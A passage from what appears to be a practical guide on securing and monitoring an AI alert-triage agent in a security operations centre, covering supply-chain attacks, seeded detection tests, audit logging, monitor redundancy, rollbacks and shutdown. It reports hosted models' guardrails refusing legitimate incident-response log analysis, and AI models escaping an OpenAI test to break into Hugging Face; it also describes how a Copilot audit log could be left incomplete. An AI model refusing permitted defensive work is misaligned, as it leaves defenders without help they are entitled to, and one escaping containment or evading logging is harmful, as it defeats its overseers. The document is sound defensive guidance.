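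Another objection to waiting is that if every customer waits a day, malware might go unnoticed for a day longer. This is less of a problem when automated scanners find the malware without anyone having to install it first. Endor Labs, which sells this kind of detection, reports that it detected each Agent Framework release within three minutes of publication. Its speed in one case doesn't show how often such scanners miss malware.

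Waiting 24 hours for a security fix can also be too slow. Clark notes that attackers exploited a recent flaw in another program, marimo, faster than the one in LiteLLM. Pinning can lengthen the delay if nobody revisits the pin. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised customers to pin a known safe version such as 1.82.6. That version was free of the malware but had the database flaw, which affected every version from 1.81.16 until LiteLLM fixed it in 1.83.7. A customer who followed the advice and then forgot about the pin would have been exposed in April.

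The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends a short review window for new releases and a faster route for urgent, verified security fixes. The invented company could use the following rules.

**The company waits seven days before installing routine updates.** The period starts when the maker publishes the version. The rule also applies to packages that other packages bring in. Waiting a week does the company little harm if the update fixes no security flaw, and it is longer than researchers needed in any of these cases. The internal mirror can enforce the rule by withholding versions less than seven days old.

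**Engineers should install security fixes within 24 hours if an outsider can reach the flaw.** They should reduce the exposure immediately, without waiting for the update. For the LiteLLM flaw, they could have cut the gateway off from the internet or blocked requests whose key field contained SQL commands, which Clark suggests for anyone who can't update at once. If nobody outside the company can reach the flaw, three days is a reasonable limit for installing the fix.

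An attacker could label malware as a security fix to exploit the faster route. Before installing a fix, an engineer should confirm that the maker's advisory names that exact version, check its signature, read the changes since the previous version, and run it in an environment with no real credentials or outside connections. If the fix contains many unrelated changes, the company can keep the temporary block in place while it investigates.

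The company also needs to hear about fixes promptly. In the LiteLLM case, a tool that relied on the global database would have picked up the notice of the flaw almost four days after the maker announced it. The company should subscribe directly to security notices for the gateway, the agent's framework and anything else that holds its keys.

**Engineers respond to malicious versions without a waiting period.** When a warning identifies one, they return to the last version known to be clean and block newer ones until the maker confirms that the attacker can no longer publish. They block newer versions because of the second Agent Framework upload.

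### A sample dependency record

Suppose the invented company built its triage agent with Microsoft's Agent Framework. The entry could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | agent-framework, official Python package, from PyPI through the internal mirror |
| Approved version | 1.26.0, with the hash of the approved file |
| Brought in by | The triage agent's own code |
| Brings in | agent-framework-core 1.26.0 and the other packages in the lock file |
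| Where it is installed | Triage server, standby server, two build machines, four engineers' laptops |
| Secrets within reach | Gateway key and SIEM credential on the servers, cloud tokens on the build machines, personal logins on the laptops |
| Installation history | Every version on each machine, with dates and times |
| Sources of warnings | The maker's security notices, OSV and two package-scanning companies |
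| Update rule | Seven days for routine updates, 24 hours for reachable security flaws |
| Owner | One named engineer and a deputy |

Software should fill in the versions and locations, since a handwritten list would soon be out of date. People have to add the owner and check the secrets. Checking the secrets is worth the effort because responders can then see which credentials to revoke before they examine any machines. A build machine needs an entry even if it stores no passwords, because it may be able to request new tokens, as the Agent Framework malware tried to do.

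A complete record of every component takes a lot of work, so the company can start with those that can read a secret or alter a verdict. The gateway, the agent's framework and the build tools would come before a library that draws charts for the monthly report. The chart library still belongs in the SBOM, because any Python package on the server could install a startup file.

### The one-hour drill

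The aim of this drill is to name every affected system within an hour of a warning. Most of the malware in these cases was taken down sooner than that, but removing a package from PyPI does not remove it from machines that have already installed it, so those machines still have to be found quickly. In the March attack, attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy and LiteLLM within hours, according to Wiz research cited by Thoughtworks.

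1. Someone outside the engineering team picks a package and version that the company really did install in the past few months, and sends the on-call engineer a mock warning. The clock starts.
2. The engineer searches the current records and the installation history. A search of current versions alone would miss a machine that has updated since.
3. The engineer searches the build logs for the whole day on which the version was available, including builds on temporary machines that no longer exist. A temporary machine may have exposed its credentials before the pipeline deleted it.
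4. A colleague checks the places that central records tend to miss, such as laptops, test servers and saved machine images. Advice in Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*, on a tampered extension called Nx Console, includes searching virtual desktop images. New desktops made from an infected image would be infected too.
5. After 30 minutes, the organiser adds a second affected version to the warning, as happened in the Cursor case. The engineer has to repeat the search without losing the first set of results.
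6. The clock stops when the engineer delivers a list of systems, with the owner of each and the secrets it could reach.
7. The organiser compares the list with a separate search of every machine for a file that the package installs.

The last step matters more than how quickly the list is finished. A list finished in 20 minutes that omits one build machine is worse than a complete list finished in 70, because that machine's credentials would remain valid while everyone believed the search was over. If the separate search finds a system missing from the list, the company should find out why it was not in the records and look for other systems that may be missing for the same reason.

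The drill should also cover a component that isn't a package, such as the hosted model. For example, the engineer could receive a mock warning that the provider changed the model's guardrails between two dates. The engineer would then need to name every system that used the model and find the verdicts it gave in that period. At the invented company, a ten-day period would include about 3,000 closed alerts. Analysts could choose which ones to re-examine only if the software had stored the model's version name with each verdict.

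## Monitoring the AI system itself

Dependency records can show which version of the triage agent assessed an alert, but not whether the agent can still recognise an attack. The fictional company has to check that separately. Otherwise, its analysts will judge the state of the network mainly by what the agent passes on, and a broken agent's output may look much like a working agent's in a quiet week.

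### How little a quiet week proves

The blind-spot argument runs as follows.

1. The company's analysts see the 1,000 alerts a month that the agent passes on and hardly any of the 9,000 that it closes.
2. The agent can go blind to some attacks and keep working normally otherwise. A faulty prompt, an intruder on the AI gateway or a disconnected log source could each cause this.
3. The analysts would then receive fewer reports of real attacks, as they also would if there were fewer attacks.
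4. Silence is therefore likely whether the agent is blind or not, so it does little to show which is true.
5. To find out, the company needs evidence from outside the agent, such as a test with a known answer or another system's records.

The agent passes on about 230 alerts a week, so it is never completely silent. But suppose a working agent reports nothing severe about the protected machines, such as the domain controllers, in 70% of weeks, and a blind agent never reports anything severe about them. If the company starts by assuming a 1% chance that the agent is blind, then in 1,000 such weeks it would be blind in 10 and working in 990. It would report nothing severe about those machines in all 10 blind weeks and in 693 of the working ones. After a week with no severe report about them, the chance that the agent is blind is therefore 10 in 703, or 1.4%.

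A missed seeded test is much stronger evidence that an agent is blind. Suppose a working agent catches 95% of the attack samples planted on these machines, while a blind one catches none. A working agent would miss a test in about 50 of its 990 weeks and a blind agent in all 10, so one miss raises the chance that the agent is blind to 17%. A second miss raises it to 80%.

The starting figure of 1% is a guess, so the table also shows the results for a starting chance of 0.1%.

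| What the company observes | Chance of blindness, starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One silent week | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Eight silent weeks in a row | 15% | 1.7% |
| One missed test | 17% | 2% |
| Two missed tests in a row | 80% | 29% |
| Three missed tests in a row | 99% | 89% |

One missed test is therefore slightly stronger evidence than eight silent weeks. These figures assume that a working agent's misses are independent. If the company planted the same sample twice, the agent might miss it twice for the same reason, and the second miss would add almost nothing to the 17%. The second sample should therefore use a different technique on a different computer.

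A working agent that catches 95% of the 60 samples planted each month still misses three, so a single miss doesn't justify switching the agent off. After a miss, the on-call analyst can plant another sample within the hour. A working agent would miss both only about once every seven months, which is rare enough for the analysts to investigate each time.

At least some tests should begin with a harmless imitation of an attack on a real computer. If engineers instead put a sample alert directly into the agent's input, the test checks only the LLM and the prompt, not the sensors and SIEM rules.

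### What to record

Tests can show that the agent is failing, and records help people find out why. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommended monitoring all of an agent's operations, including internal processes, rather than only its inputs and outputs. Their joint guidance on AI agents calls for logs of tool use, retrieved information, and changes to identities and privileges. Kim likewise argues that a team should be able to trace, validate and, if necessary, reverse every action an AI system initiates.

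For the triage agent, seven kinds of record would cover most investigations.

| Record | What it should contain | What should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The service account, server and credential behind each request | Use of the agent's account from any other server |
| Input source | The SIEM's reference for each log entry, the sensor that wrote it and a hash of the text sent to the LLM | A verdict based on entries that the SIEM doesn't have |
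| Model and prompt version | The version name returned by the provider and the exact prompt in use | Any version without an approved change |
| Tool calls | The tool, the request, the result and whether the policy code allowed it | A refused call, or a call that only one system recorded |
| Verdict | The verdict or null result, the evidence cited and the time | Two missed tests in a row, or a cluster of refusals |
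| Configuration changes | The old and new settings, who changed them and who approved | Anyone turning off a log or approving their own change |
| Disabled sensors | The last contact from every sensor and data feed | A computer that is active on the network while its sensor is silent |

The last alarm, for silent sensors, needs to be checked against the network equipment, because hundreds of the company's 2,000 computers may be switched off at night and an alarm for each one would be useless. If the equipment shows that a computer is connected but its sensor has reported nothing for an hour, someone should look at the computer.

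The LLM's explanation of its verdict is worth keeping, but it is also an LLM output and may be wrong. The joint guidance suggests looking for discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour. For example, if the explanation mentions only a search for the computer's owner but the endpoint management tool has received a request to isolate the computer, an analyst should see both records side by side.

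### Where to keep the records and who reads them

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may work outside the boundary an organisation monitors, so the agent's own log may not show everything they do. The company should therefore have each connected system record its side of every exchange with the agent. The gateway can record requests to the LLM, the SIEM can record the agent's searches, and the endpoint management tool can record isolation requests. These records will keep arriving even if an intruder takes over the agent's server.

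The agent's logs belong in append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. The joint guidance recommends isolating agents where they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. The agent's administrators need the same restriction, because an intruder may be using one of their accounts. The storage should have its own logins and its own administrators, perhaps in the internal audit team. The attacker behind the October LiteLLM release deleted the records of the release run, but copies in a separate store would have survived.

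Append-only storage can't correct a false entry or preserve one that never reaches it. Each system should number its entries so that missing ones can be noticed, and send a short signal every few minutes even when it has nothing to report. If the signal stops, a fixed rule should raise an alarm.

The company should keep the basic records for at least a year. The master key that LiteLLM leaked kept working for 136 days, so a company that had a similar leak but kept logs for only 90 days would have deleted the records of the leak before the attacker used the key.

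Urgent alarms go to the on-call analyst. Someone who doesn't administer the agent should read the list of configuration changes every week, because an administrator who turned off a log might otherwise be the only person reviewing that change. The joint guidance prioritises cases where a guardrail fired or a human reviewer refused an action, and suggests automatically restricting an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour. The company could automatically suspend the response account during triage if an isolation request is missing from the agent's own records.

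### The gap in Microsoft Copilot's audit log

An audit log can be incomplete even without an intrusion, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows. Copilot can summarise a company's files, and Microsoft's audit log is supposed to record which files it opened and for whom. On 4 July 2025, Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that the log sometimes left out this information. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause the omission just by asking Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it.

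Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty, while heise's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports more specifically that Microsoft's system recorded an event but left out the file's name. In each version, an investigator who searched the log for that file would not have found Copilot's access to it.

Korman reported the flaw immediately. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to 17 August. According to Korman, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical" and declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier for tracking a vulnerability, saying that customers had nothing to install and that the flaw wasn't critical. On 14 August, it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. heise criticises Microsoft's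 handling, but its account of these exchanges seems to come from Korman too.

An automatic fix protects customers from then on, but it can't restore the missing entries. Customers who didn't know about the flaw had no reason to distrust their old logs. The flaw may have lasted a long time, since Bargury, the chief technology officer of the AI security company Zenity, had described it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Korman thinks many logs are wrong because the flaw could be triggered by accident. Neither account gives a count of missing entries, and it can't be determined from the log.

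According to Pistachio, when Copilot opens a file, the log doesn't also show an ordinary file access by the user. Korman considers this correct, because the user didn't open the file directly, but it left no second entry to compare with Copilot's. The invented company's SIEM should therefore record every search by the triage agent, whatever the agent's own software records.

Korman found the flaw while deliberately triggering log entries to test a product. The company can run a similar test every week by having the agent perform a known search and checking that both systems recorded it. The company should word the request differently each time, because the wording determined whether Copilot's record was complete.

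### How many organisations monitor their AI

Surveys suggest that many organisations know little about how well their AI systems work, but most of the figures come from companies that sell related products.

The most relevant survey is the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), which reports answers from 536 IT and security professionals. Only 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches, while 45% track time and cost savings. The survey also found that 41% run AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems, which is the closest result to independent monitoring. The SANS Institute (2026) names 14 sponsors, including Datadog, Google, Microsoft, Swimlane, Wiz and Zenity.

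Bromiley also puts monitoring for breaches, as part of AI governance, at 16%. The four governance activities in the results add up to 91%, so respondents may have had to choose just one, and the 16% shouldn't be read as the share of organisations that monitor their AI at all.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, has surveyed companies about AI agents in general. In a survey commissioned by Strata Identity, 84% doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), commissioned by Aembit, found that 68% couldn't clearly separate agents' activity from people's. Both sponsors sell identity management. A third survey, commissioned by Zenity, found that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in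 the past year, and it reports that detection and response took hours or even days (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026).

Two vendor surveys cover monitoring more directly. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that 69% of respondents use such software while introducing agents but only 57% while operating them. *State of Agent Engineering*, by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, reports that 52.4% of respondents evaluate agents on prepared test sets and 37.3% on live use.

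The UK government, not a vendor, funds DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which had its fieldwork between August and December 2025. According to a summary for businesses in Northern Ireland, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 31% of UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had security measures for its risks. But the question covers any security measure, and many of the 31% had not yet started using AI.

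These percentages describe different groups and different practices, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also don't measure how many SOCs check their AI security system with something that works independently of it. The closest figures are the 25% and 41% from SANS.

### Does every monitor need a monitor?

If the triage agent needs a monitor because it can fail unnoticed, the monitor seems to need one too, and so on. Adding layers can't remove the risk completely because every layer can fail. How much each layer reduces the risk depends mainly on whether the layers fail together.

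Suppose two monitors check the agent's verdicts and each misses a fraction *p* = 10% of the wrong ones. If the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance that both miss a given wrong verdict is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

| Relationship between the monitors | Both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Identical | 10% |

A second copy of the same monitor therefore adds nothing, and more layers may add little even when they aren't copies. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because all the monitors use one log collector, which makes them give the same result half the time. A third monitor would then reduce the joint miss rate only from 5.5% to 5.05%, and no number of further monitors could bring it below 5%, while two independent monitors would bring it to 1%.

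Tsegai and colleagues compared five investigation methods and found that all five missed the same 26 attack alerts. Judging by their individual miss rates, all five would have missed at most about nine of the same alerts if their errors had been independent. The larger overlap isn't surprising, since the methods shared a model and a set of logs, and some attacks were presumably harder to recognise than others.

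The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. It also suggests having redundant agents validate one another's outputs, but warns elsewhere that one compromised agent can mislead others by exploiting their trust. Redundant agents should therefore count as independent monitors only if they have separate inputs and preferably different models.

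The company can measure how much the two monitors' mistakes overlap by replaying 200 verdicts it knows to be wrong to both monitors in a test environment. If each monitor misses 20, the number missed by both should be about two if their mistakes are independent, 11 if the correlation is 0.5, and 20 if the monitors are effectively identical. The test only measures mistakes in judgement. To find shared dependencies, engineers need to trace each monitor's data, credentials, servers and administrators back to their sources.

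The chain of monitors can end because a monitor can be simpler than the system it checks. For example, a fixed rule could call the on-call analyst if the agent has not caught a test in 24 hours. The rule doesn't have to judge alerts, and text in a log can't stop it from making the call. An engineer can read the code in a few minutes and test it by withholding a result and waiting for the call.

The server that runs the rule can still fail, so it should send a message every hour to an outside monitoring service, which should call the analyst if the message doesn't arrive. The company can test the outside service by stopping the messages once a month. The problem would then go unnoticed only if two simple systems and a person all failed at once, and another layer would probably not be worth adding.

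A product from a different vendor can also end the chain, because its faults and credentials are likely to differ. But the purchasing team should ask which LLM the product uses and where it gets its logs. Two vendors may send their requests to the same model provider, and then one outage or one piece of planted text could affect both.

A person can check things that neither a rule nor another product covers. Once a month, an analyst could simulate an attack on a computer, find the original log line, and follow it through the SIEM and the agent to the queue. The analyst should work from the original records and look at the agent's verdict last. Human checks are too slow for hourly protection, but they can reveal that the rule and the agent have relied on the same broken sensor for weeks.

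### What full logging costs

The records of a triage agent this size need little storage. If the full record of one alert takes 50 kilobytes, 10,000 alerts a month take about 500 megabytes, or 6 gigabytes a year. Even if the records were twenty times larger, a year's worth would fit on an ordinary laptop. The company can save space by storing the standing instructions once per version, and by referring to log entries the SIEM already keeps instead of copying them. The SIEM must then keep those entries for as long as the company keeps the records that refer to them.

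Reading an AI system's logs is harder than collecting them. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful information hard to extract. Al Bawaba's *SANS 2025 SOC Survey Exposes Critical Gaps* reports that 42% of SOCs send all incoming data to a SIEM without a defined strategy for managing or retrieving it. Before deciding what to log, the company should decide which questions an investigator will need to answer. It should then check that someone can retrieve the answers in a few minutes.

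Privacy is the stronger argument against recording everything. NHI Management Group points out that logs can contain prompts, secrets and user data, so even a tool that only reads them has sensitive access. The triage agent's records would include employees' file names and web addresses, and sometimes a password someone mistakenly typed into the username field. An intruder who reached the archive could learn a lot about the company and about what its agent tends to miss.

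Microsoft separates the two kinds of information for Copilot. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that the main audit log holds only metadata, such as when someone used Copilot, and that investigators get the prompts through a separate legal and compliance tool. This limits who can read people's conversations, and it also makes the metadata more important, as the missing file names showed.

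The company could adopt the same division, keeping metadata for a year and the full text for six months. Analysts would use the metadata every day, and two people would have to approve access to the text. Six months would cover a delay like the 136 days at LiteLLM. The company can keep the text of missed attacks longer, after removing personal details, because engineers will need those cases for testing.

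Append-only storage prevents anyone from removing a password or an employee's private message before the retention period ends. The company can encrypt the text of each alert with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. Deleting a key makes that alert's text unreadable but leaves its metadata and hash in place. An intruder could also delete keys to destroy evidence, so each deletion should require two people and leave a permanent record of who approved it.

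## Managing updates, failures and shutdown

A security tool may stop working because of an update that somebody installed on purpose. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a routine update to Falcon, its endpoint detection product. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

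### How one file crashed the machines

Part of Falcon's sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault in one program can bring down the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small file of matching rules. The company sends out such files between software releases so that the sensor can recognise new attack techniques, and it classes them as configuration data, not code. The sensor also contains machine-learning models, but they did not cause the crash.

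1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to the sensor. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests didn't reveal the mismatch. They used 12 fixed cases with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The first rules that customers received also had a wildcard there.
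3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field.
4. The validator, a program that checks these files before release, compared the rules with the faulty definition and passed them.
5. The sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

A staged release, which sends an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working, would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike did not use one for these rule files. Customers could delay new versions of the sensor but had less control over the rule files, so even those who delayed sensor updates could receive the faulty file.

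Recovery took days, although VentureBeat calls the event a 78-minute outage. Affected computers restarted repeatedly or stopped in recovery mode, which made it hard to send them a fix over the network. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include sensors on computers that never crashed, so they make recovery look faster than it was for affected customers.

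### What has changed since

CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests with real values in every field. It also began releasing rule files in stages. Company executive Meyers told a US House subcommittee that the files now go to "increasing rings of deployment", as SecurityWeek reports, and that CrowdStrike can withdraw one before it reaches most customers. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode by itself. Customers can set separate schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or stay on one version of the files.

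Microsoft (2025) required security vendors in its partner programme to use gradual releases, monitoring and incident response tests. It has also introduced Quick Machine Recovery, which it describes as a way to remotely repair computers that fail to start. On 17 November 2026, the company released a platform that lets security products do more of their work outside the kernel, according to Microsoft's *What's next*.

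IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that that release doesn't mean vendors have moved their products yet. CrowdStrike argued in 2025 that security products still needed kernel access because attackers operate there too. The experts CIO Dive interviewed earlier in 2026 had similar concerns. Outside the kernel, a product may detect a malicious program too late to stop it, and malware has a better chance of disabling the product. The new platform is meant to address these objections by having Windows carry out the most delicate operations on the product's behalf. It should make crashes less severe, but a security product could still hang or apply the wrong rules.

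### Releasing a new model or prompt

A new model, prompt or score threshold can change an AI security system's verdicts without any change to its code. CrowdStrike's faulty rule file was also a configuration change, and it passed a check that contained the same error as the file. Format checks on a new prompt can also miss errors, because a prompt can be valid text and still make the invented company's agent close alerts about real attacks. This failure would be harder to notice than a crash, because analysts may welcome a shorter alert queue.

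The company can release every new version of its agent in five steps.

1. **Replay past cases.** Both versions judge the same 200 confirmed attacks and 2,000 harmless alerts, with examples from every detection rule. The company needs to save the evidence for these cases, because the SIEM may have deleted the original logs. Since an LLM can give different answers to the same input, the old version should judge the set twice. The differences between its two runs show how much variation to expect from chance.

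2. **Run the new version beside the old one for a week.** The new version reads all of the week's 2,333 or so alerts but has no permission to close them. Analysts will investigate the 233 or so that the old version passes on anyway, so they will discover at no extra cost whether the new version would have closed a real attack among them. They should also check some alerts that only the new version would pass on, which may be attacks the old version misses.

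3. **Release it to a small share.** For two weeks, the new version handles a random 10% of alerts, or about 467, none of them from protected machines. The old version keeps running in the background, and the software closes an alert in this share only if both versions judge it harmless.

4. **Compare the results with limits written beforehand.** Engineers who have spent a month on a new prompt may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

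5. **Expand or roll back.** If the results are within the limits, the new version takes half of the alerts for a week and then all of them. Protected machines and the power to isolate computers come last.

This takes about a month, which is too slow if attackers are already using text that fools the old version. In an emergency, the company could do the replay in a few hours and then run both versions on every alert, closing an alert only if both versions would close it. Analysts would receive more alerts for a while, but the new version could not close any alert that the old one would have passed on to them.

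### A rollback threshold

The random 10% will contain only two or three real attacks in two weeks, far too few to measure a miss rate. The company should so use all 60 of the month's seeded samples in those two weeks and give each one to both versions. The following limits assume that a working version misses 5% of samples, closes 90% of alerts and fails to return a verdict on 1%.

| Measure for the new version | Expected from a working version | Roll back at |
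|---|---|---|
| Seeded samples missed, out of 60 | 3 | 7 |
| Alerts judged harmless, out of 467 | 420 | 440 |
| Alerts with no verdict, out of 467 | 5 | 14 |

If the new version misses 5% of attacks, as the old one does, there is about a 3% chance that it will miss seven or more samples and the company will roll it back unnecessarily. If it misses 20%, the chance of a rollback is about 97%. But if it misses 10%, the chance is only 39%, so the company will probably keep a version that misses twice as many attacks as the old one.

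Comparing the two versions sample by sample helps with those. Suppose they give different results on nine samples, and the old version caught eight of the nine. If the versions were equally good, the new one would do this badly or worse only about 2% of the time, so the company should stop the release even if total misses are below seven. If only the new version classifies a real attack as harmless, even once, the company should also pause the release until an engineer has read the case.

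Conventional code can apply the limits in the table and switch back automatically. The company must keep the old prompt, settings and software ready to run. It also needs to know when its provider will retire the old model, because it may not be able to roll back after that date.

### Losing a hosted model

A provider can withdraw a model with almost no notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it received a US government directive to stop foreign nationals from using the model, according to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, after more than 18 days; Bove (2026) also reports the return. Anthropic gave no date for restoring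 access through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a stricter safety classifier, which it said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. A SOC that reconnected its agent on 1 July could therefore have received verdicts from both models. A returning model should go through the same release steps as a new one.

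Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so a customer could have switched to one of them the same evening. Switching would not help if the provider suspended the customer's account or had an outage affecting all its models. The company could fall back first to another model from the same provider, then to one from a different provider, and then to one on its own servers. Each model needs its own prompt and a replay before the company relies on it, because a design that suits one model can fail on another, as AIDA did with Llama 3.1 8B.

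Most outages are much shorter than the Fable suspension. In a four-hour outage, the company receives about 56 alerts, which analysts could read in less than five hours. It can let ordinary alerts wait and send only the most serious to a person.

A hosted model can also refuse a task while running normally. In July 2026, AI models escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own LLM-based triage helped detect the intrusion. But when staff sent the attack logs to hosted models for analysis, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

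The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. They used it on Hugging Face's own servers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, so none of the attack data or stolen credentials in the logs had to leave the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) goes further, claiming that effective defence would have been impossible without the switch. Hugging Face's own account supports the weaker claim that the investigation would have been much slower. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, says in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or providers that flag their accounts during an incident. His business depends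 on open models. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputes the broader argument that such models necessarily help defenders more than attackers.

Hugging Face advises having a capable local model tested and ready before an incident, which a SOC can do without settling that dispute. The SOC should download the model, test it on logs from old attacks and make sure the necessary hardware is available. OpenAI and Anthropic also run restricted-access programmes for their most capable cyber models, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Anyone who wants to join one should apply early, since approval is unlikely to come during an incident.

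### Failing open or failing closed

If no fallback model works either, the surrounding software must still handle the alerts, files and requests that keep arriving. Failing open keeps work moving but gives intruders a reason to break the check. Failing closed removes that reason, though an intruder may then break the check to stop the work. The better choice depends on whether an intrusion or a stoppage would do more harm, and on how soon a person can step in.

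| System | If it fails open | If it fails closed | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scanner in the build pipeline | Unchecked code can reach every customer | Releases stop, including security fixes | Closed, with a conventional scanner and two people's approval for urgent releases |
| Triage agent | Alerts close unread | About 333 alerts a day wait for people | Closed, with priority rules for the queue |
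| Automatic responder | Intruders stay connected | Isolating every suspect computer could stop the company's work | No new isolations, and an immediate call to the on-call analyst |

Blocking every program the scanner can't check would be the wrong default on employees' laptops, because a failure would then stop work across the company, much as CrowdStrike's did. A laptop scanner that fails should return to its last working version and apply conventional rules until engineers have repaired it.

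The responder is the hardest case because isolating computers and leaving them connected can both do serious damage. Its failure is no new evidence that any particular computer is under attack, so it shouldn't trigger new isolations. But computers that the responder has already isolated should stay isolated. If they reconnected automatically when it failed, an intruder could regain access by crashing it.

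### Doing the work by hand

Failing closed is safe only if someone reviews the queued alerts. The agent normally closes 9,000 alerts a month, which would take 750 hours to review at five minutes each. If an analyst can spend 150 hours a month on alerts, this would take five additional analysts. An 18-day interruption, about as long as Fable's, would require 450 hours of review.

The company is unlikely to have five spare analysts, so it has to decide in advance which alerts its staff will read first. If it can free ten hours a day for all alerts by postponing other work, staff can review 120 of the about 333 alerts that arrive daily.

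| Order | What analysts review | Reviews a day | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alerts about protected machines and administrators' accounts | 20 | 1 h 40 min |
| 2 | Other alerts with a high risk score from conventional rules | 50 | 4 h 10 min |
| 3 | Groups of alerts from one computer within an hour, reviewed together | 30 | 2 h 30 min |
| 4 | A random sample of the rest | 20 | 1 h 40 min |

A conventional risk score could possibly do much of this sorting, because *Dynamic Reasoning* found that one sent most of the detected attacks in a simulated company straight to analysts. A poorly tuned score could do much worse. The random sample is there partly because intruders may guess the priority rules and keep their activity ranked low.

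Alerts that nobody reviews while the agent is down should stay open, marked as unread. Once the agent is running again, it can assess them, starting with the oldest. If a manager closes them all to clear the screen, the company has failed open, because it has dismissed alerts without review.

Analysts need to practice a plan like this. After a year of working with the agent, they may no longer remember how to find a computer's owner or its earlier alerts without it. For half a day every three months, the company could take away the agent's permission to close alerts and have the analysts work through the list. This would also show whether five minutes per alert is realistic. At ten minutes, they could review only 60 alerts a day, and the first two groups alone would exceed that.

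### Shutting down and recovering

Some faults don't require a complete shutdown. If the agent has missed two seeded tests in a row and there is no sign of an intruder, the company can withdraw the agent's permission to close alerts and keep using it to sort the queue. If someone may have taken control of the agent, the company can't trust its ranking either and should switch it off. The on-call analyst should have authority to do either without asking a manager.

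Products for stopping agents have begun to appear. In November 2026, CrowdStrike announced an "AI Kill Switch" that it says can terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting, cut off its network access and log the action. At launch it worked at a gateway, with endpoint support to follow. The announcement contains no test results. These actions would stop the agent, but a thief who had copied its credentials could still use them from another machine, so a full shutdown has to start with revoking the credentials.

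1. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** The response account comes first because it can isolate computers, followed by the triage account, the gateway key and the account that reads the SIEM. Analysts should test each revocation, as they do in the drill. They should also cut the agent's server off from the network but leave it switched on, because turning it off would erase evidence held in memory.

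2. **Preserve the records.** Before anyone repairs anything, an engineer copies the server's memory and disk, the prompt, the settings and the knowledge base. The logs in separate storage should already be safe, but someone must suspend any scheduled deletion.

3. **Switch to the fallback.** A second person should do this while the first is still revoking credentials, so that new alerts don't go unread. If a tested fallback model is available and does not share the suspected fault, it can take over triage. Otherwise, analysts follow the priority list.

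4. **Re-examine verdicts since the last known good time.** This is the latest moment at which independent evidence shows that the agent was sound, which may be well before anybody noticed a problem. After a faulty prompt change, it is the moment before the change. After an intrusion, it is the moment before the intruder first got in. At LiteLLM, the attacker had access for 11 days before the malicious release. A caught seeded test isn't enough to set this time, because an intruder may have altered the agent's treatment of only one kind of alert.

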